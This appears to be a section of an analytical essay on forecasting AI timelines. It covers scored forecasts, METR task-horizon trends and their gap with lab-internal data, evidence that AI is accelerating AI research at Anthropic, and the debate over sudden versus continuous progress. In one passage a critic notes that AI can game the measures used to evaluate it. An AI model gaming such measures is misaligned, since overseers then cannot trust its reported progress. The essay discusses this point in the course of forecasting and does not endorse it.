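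Scoring forecasts before they are due also exaggerates how often people expect too little. By 2026, a forecast that something will happen by 2030 can have proved too slow, but it can't yet have proved too fast. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters date 100 events five years ahead, giving each a 50 percent chance of happening by then. With a constant yearly chance, about 19 events will happen in the first eighteen months. All 19 will have come early, and the other 81 will still be pending. Someone who looks only at the settled cases will conclude that the forecasters were always too cautious. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 is still pending and may prove too high.

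Questions with a fixed date avoid this problem. Forecasters were close on two of the seven in Epoch AI's table, too low on three and too high on two. They still leaned toward underestimating capabilities, but much less than "almost everyone underestimated it" implies.

The misses also have common causes. The same language models improved at all four AI tests in the 2022 tournament, for largely the same reasons. Anyone who failed to foresee that development would have missed all four, so they are closer to one miss than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, which would suggest very poor judgment if the results were independent. The results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's horizon also share causes with one another.

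In the same tournament, participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines did. The horizon was two years in both cases, so the direction of the error depended on the technology.

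Forecasters' short-run accuracy has had little relation to their long-run views. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about risks up to 2100. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to beat humans at everything by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. So Todd's scores can show who misjudged the last eighteen months, but not whose date for human-level AI is right. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century. They had already underestimated progress several times by then.

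Past misses can't simply be added to the next forecast either, because forecasters learn. Todd reports having corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and having been more accurate since. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, moving their dates earlier at once after METR's November report, partly because of progress in mathematics. If they have corrected enough, their next errors should be in both directions. If they have overcorrected, their forecasts will start to resemble those of the company leaders.

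The mathematics result is stronger evidence for anyone who had chosen it as a test in advance. Aaronson, a computer scientist who was himself a skeptic, recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have said that AI solving Millennium problems would be the time to panic. He gives no names or dates, so this is a recollection of a general attitude, not a written forecast. But anyone who held that view in 2006 doesn't need a large sample of forecasts to see that the condition has been met.

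## What the pattern can support in an AI timeline

By Bayes' rule, AI's decades of disappointing progress add little to the case that it will surge, even if technologies lag before they surge.

Suppose 30 percent of new technologies eventually surge. Suppose also that 90 percent of those start slowly, and that 80 percent of the technologies that never surge start slowly too. The chance that a slow starter will surge is then

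P(surge | slow start) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

The slow start raised the estimate from 30 to 33 percent. To raise it to 80 percent, a slow start would have to be more than nine times as common among successes as among failures. That is very unlikely, because technologies that never surge nearly always start slowly. If 95 percent of the failures start slowly, the estimate falls to 29 percent. These inputs are all invented, but no plausible ones would make a slow start strong evidence of a later surge.

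The argument is also out of date for AI's abilities, which have been growing fast for several years. It is still unclear how long this growth will last, and the slow-then-sudden pattern doesn't help predict it.

The pattern also doesn't supply a date, because a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the starting point. Energy technologies took an average of 22 years to get from first sale to the start of large-scale growth. Counting 22 years from the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name leads to 1978. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 leads to 2034, and counting from the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, leads to 2039.

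### Dates from a measured trend

METR's task time horizon does give dates, because it has a level and a growth rate. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the level at up to 27 hours for public models and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, so a month-long horizon is log₂(167/27), or 2.6, doublings away.

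| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At the older rate of 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| A working month, 80% success | 5.1 | 18 months | 36 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

The middle row assumes that success falls with task length as gradually as in the earlier example (β = 0.8), which puts today's 80 percent horizon at just under five hours.

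The doubling time affects the projected dates more than the starting horizon does. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts every date in the 3.6-month column by about four months. Using the older doubling time moves the last date by 21 months. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's.

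Nobody knows whether the trend will stay exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because early data don't show where growth will level off, as they would not have for hybrid corn. Growth could also become faster than exponential. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the formula would give an infinite horizon after 36 months, much as the hyperbola fitted to warships gave an infinitely large ship.

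### Horizons inside the laboratories

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these dates are much too early because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on what AI does inside those companies. At 80 percent success, horizons estimated from the models' test scores were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models of September 1, 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

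The gap is much smaller at 50 percent success. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27. (The agents also failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models, so the average hides a lot of variation.)

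One objection Naam discusses is that some internal tasks may be impossible, which could explain why the 80 percent figure is so low. If a model has a 27-hour horizon and β = 0.8, and 15 percent of the tasks it gets are impossible, it must succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones to succeed on 80 percent overall. Its 80 percent horizon then falls from almost five hours to about 50 minutes, while its 50 percent horizon falls only from 27 hours to 17. Impossible tasks may therefore partly explain a short 80 percent horizon.

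Even so, Naam is right that the gap exists. METR compares its horizons to what a newly hired contractor could do without knowing the project. It has also found that AI agents score much lower when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

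A constant gap only delays the dates, by a year at the current pace if the gap is tenfold (3.3 doublings) and by a year and a half if it is 33-fold (five doublings). More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the horizon for real work will grow more slowly than METR's, and the dates could move by many years. But the evidence covers four months at one company. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, and some critics respond that Anthropic may be far ahead.

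METR has begun to test models on less well-defined work. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

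### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do AI research, its progress might speed up further progress. In that case, past technologies such as hybrid corn and electric motors would be a poor guide to AI timelines, because people did the research that improved them.

The best public evidence that this has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks a small team examined Anthropic's internal test scores, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in computing does not explain the speedup. But the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies'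 models are included. Anthropic also redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," so outsiders must either trust METR's judgment or rely on the weaker public evidence.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

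Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the researchers' output, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power, and their growth rates add up. If algorithms used to contribute half of the total and computing keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Algorithmic research also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally:

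speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labor. Later discoveries are also harder to make, so Cotra guesses that the current speedup in labor is about tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

That agreement is weak support, since people judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a better test, in which people were randomly assigned an older or a newer Claude model and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold gain compares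 two AI models, not AI with no AI, and it comes from a pilot with one task whose result is easy to measure.

Whether such gains compound depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of research. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three-quarters as long (1.5/2). If the first takes four months, all later ones together fit within another year. If each doubling needs three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research. Nobody has measured how fast the required work grows well enough to tell these cases apart.

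The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the first case is likely. In their November update, which combines several methods, Lifland and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Before the METR report, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

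| What the forecasters extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste," in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup reported by Anthropic's own staff, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Software speedup per point on an index of test scores | July or December 2027 |
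| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The five dates agree closely, but they are not independent forecasts, because most depend on roughly a year of data about one company. The last row is the least convincing. The full model gave METR's result a very low probability, and the forecasters then kept the few runs that matched it. When a model does that badly, it may be wrong, and its surviving runs deserve little extra trust. Lifland and colleagues list possible reasons for the failure but say they reached no strong conclusions. Requiring only a modest speedup in May as well also made the dates later.

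Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar view from mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Patel expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the top experts in every field by 2030. AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, largely through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighboring fields. Patel thinks AI research rewards these habits even more than mathematics does, because a laboratory wants a working recipe and doesn't need a new theory. One researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

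The philosopher Toby Ord replies that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. This is a good reply if AI research consists mostly of well-defined problems, so it matters a great deal who defines them. A critic, Cindy Wu, argued that choosing a measure that AI can't game is most of the work. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) argues that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. METR's failed experiment with AI-designed evaluations supports Wu, since designing a good test is the skill in question. But it doesn't refute Patel, because people could keep choosing the tests while AI does the rest.

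The companies' descriptions fit this division of labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that take a few days under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag its measures of research activity. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

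Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on November 27, 2026, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has long argued that computing power limits research because ideas need experiments. In Cotra's formula, enough labor can make up for any shortage of computing power. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, extra labor is useless once all the machines are busy. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Erdil's view, at least for small speedups. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so public evidence can't settle the central dispute.

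Some technologies have already contributed to their own improvement. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and the improvement stayed exponential. But people still did the thinking, and the number of engineers grew slowly. None of the technologies in the adoption, productivity and performance records could replace the researchers improving it. Those records therefore contain no example of the feedback loop that Lifland and colleagues predict, whether successful or failed, and can't provide a base rate for it.

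### A jump or a steeper slope

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have debated for years whether the change will be sudden. Yudkowsky expects AI to have little economic effect until it crosses some threshold, and then to advance suddenly. Christiano expects continuous but very fast change. His 2018 test for this is whether world output doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes over twenty years to double, so even Christiano's "slow" version would be far faster than past growth.

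Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question about the near future on which they disagreed. In late 2021, Christiano gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. AI succeeded, so someone who had found them equally credible should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one. That is a modest update from one question. Christiano had also given the result a higher chance than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

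The measured trends since then look more like Christiano's picture. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trends became steeper without a sudden leap. It also warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted that much larger training runs had not produced very large jumps.

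Whether progress seems to jump can also depend on which models an observer can see. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could describe 2026 as ordinary progress apart from a single step at Anthropic's Mythos model. That account fails once the company's unreleased models are included, because progress there had been faster throughout. The public may therefore see a jump where people inside the company saw steady improvement.

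Yudkowsky could still be right that AI's effects will be sudden, because steady improvement can cross a threshold, as it did with the first transatlantic flight. An AI that needs human help once a day may be only slightly less capable than one that never needs it, but only the second could run a laboratory by itself.

### Ability, adoption and economic effect

An AI timeline can be about any of three dates, and different parts of the historical record bear on them.

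| Date in question | Relevant record |
|---|---|
| When AI will be able to do a task | Performance trends, the search for jumps, and scored AI forecasts |
| When people will use it widely | Hybrid corn, household goods, wind and solar power, and driverless cars |
| When it will raise output | Factory electrification |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, products built on those methods, and adoption by people and organizations. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, which is low where mistakes are dangerous. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

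The slow rollout of driverless cars supports them. But their argument is about the second and third dates, and gives little reason to push back the first. Someone can consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a slow transformation of hospitals.

The argument is weakest inside AI companies, which have no outside buyers to persuade and little old equipment to protect. Patel reports that the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of AI agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026. If AI's future abilities depend mostly on AI research, slow adoption in the rest of the economy won't hold those abilities back much.

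AI revenue has grown far faster than a decades-long lag might suggest. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

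Suppose one company earns 10 units and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Revenue measures what customers pay rather than what they gain, so it is better evidence of adoption than of productivity.

### What a forecaster can take from the pattern

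The pattern justifies a wider range of dates. For example, a forecaster estimating when AI will reach a month-long time horizon might give a 55 percent chance that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months or faster, 25 percent that the doubling time returns to seven months, and 20 percent that the horizon levels off first. That gives a 55 percent chance of reaching the target by about September 2027 and 80 percent by mid-2028, with 20 percent left for much later or never. These weights are a judgment. The history of nuclear power is a reason to keep some probability on levelling off, but the history of solar power is a reason not to make that probability large merely because fast growth seems unnatural. Neither history is a reason to move the middle of the range earlier or later.

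A forecaster should also plot AI's progress on a logarithmic scale, for the same reason as with hybrid corn. As the revenue example shows, a bend in the line can still mislead when the total combines things that grow at different rates, so it helps to plot the parts too.

The pattern also gives good reason to distrust arguments that rest on "it has not happened yet." Suppose one theory puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by now at 5 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. The absence of one multiplies the odds of the first theory against the second by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. For the same reason, the lack of a surge in AI so far is weak evidence that one is about to come.

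If a forecaster gave advanced AI a substantial chance of arriving by a certain date, its absence after that date is evidence against the forecast. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Erdil gives a 20 percent chance of AI better than any human expert, over a period that runs one year longer. If we treat the two descriptions as equivalent, Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that 2028 will begin without such AI, and Erdil gives at least about 80 percent. If that happens, someone who now considers the two forecasts equally credible should then put between 55 and 70 percent on Erdil's.
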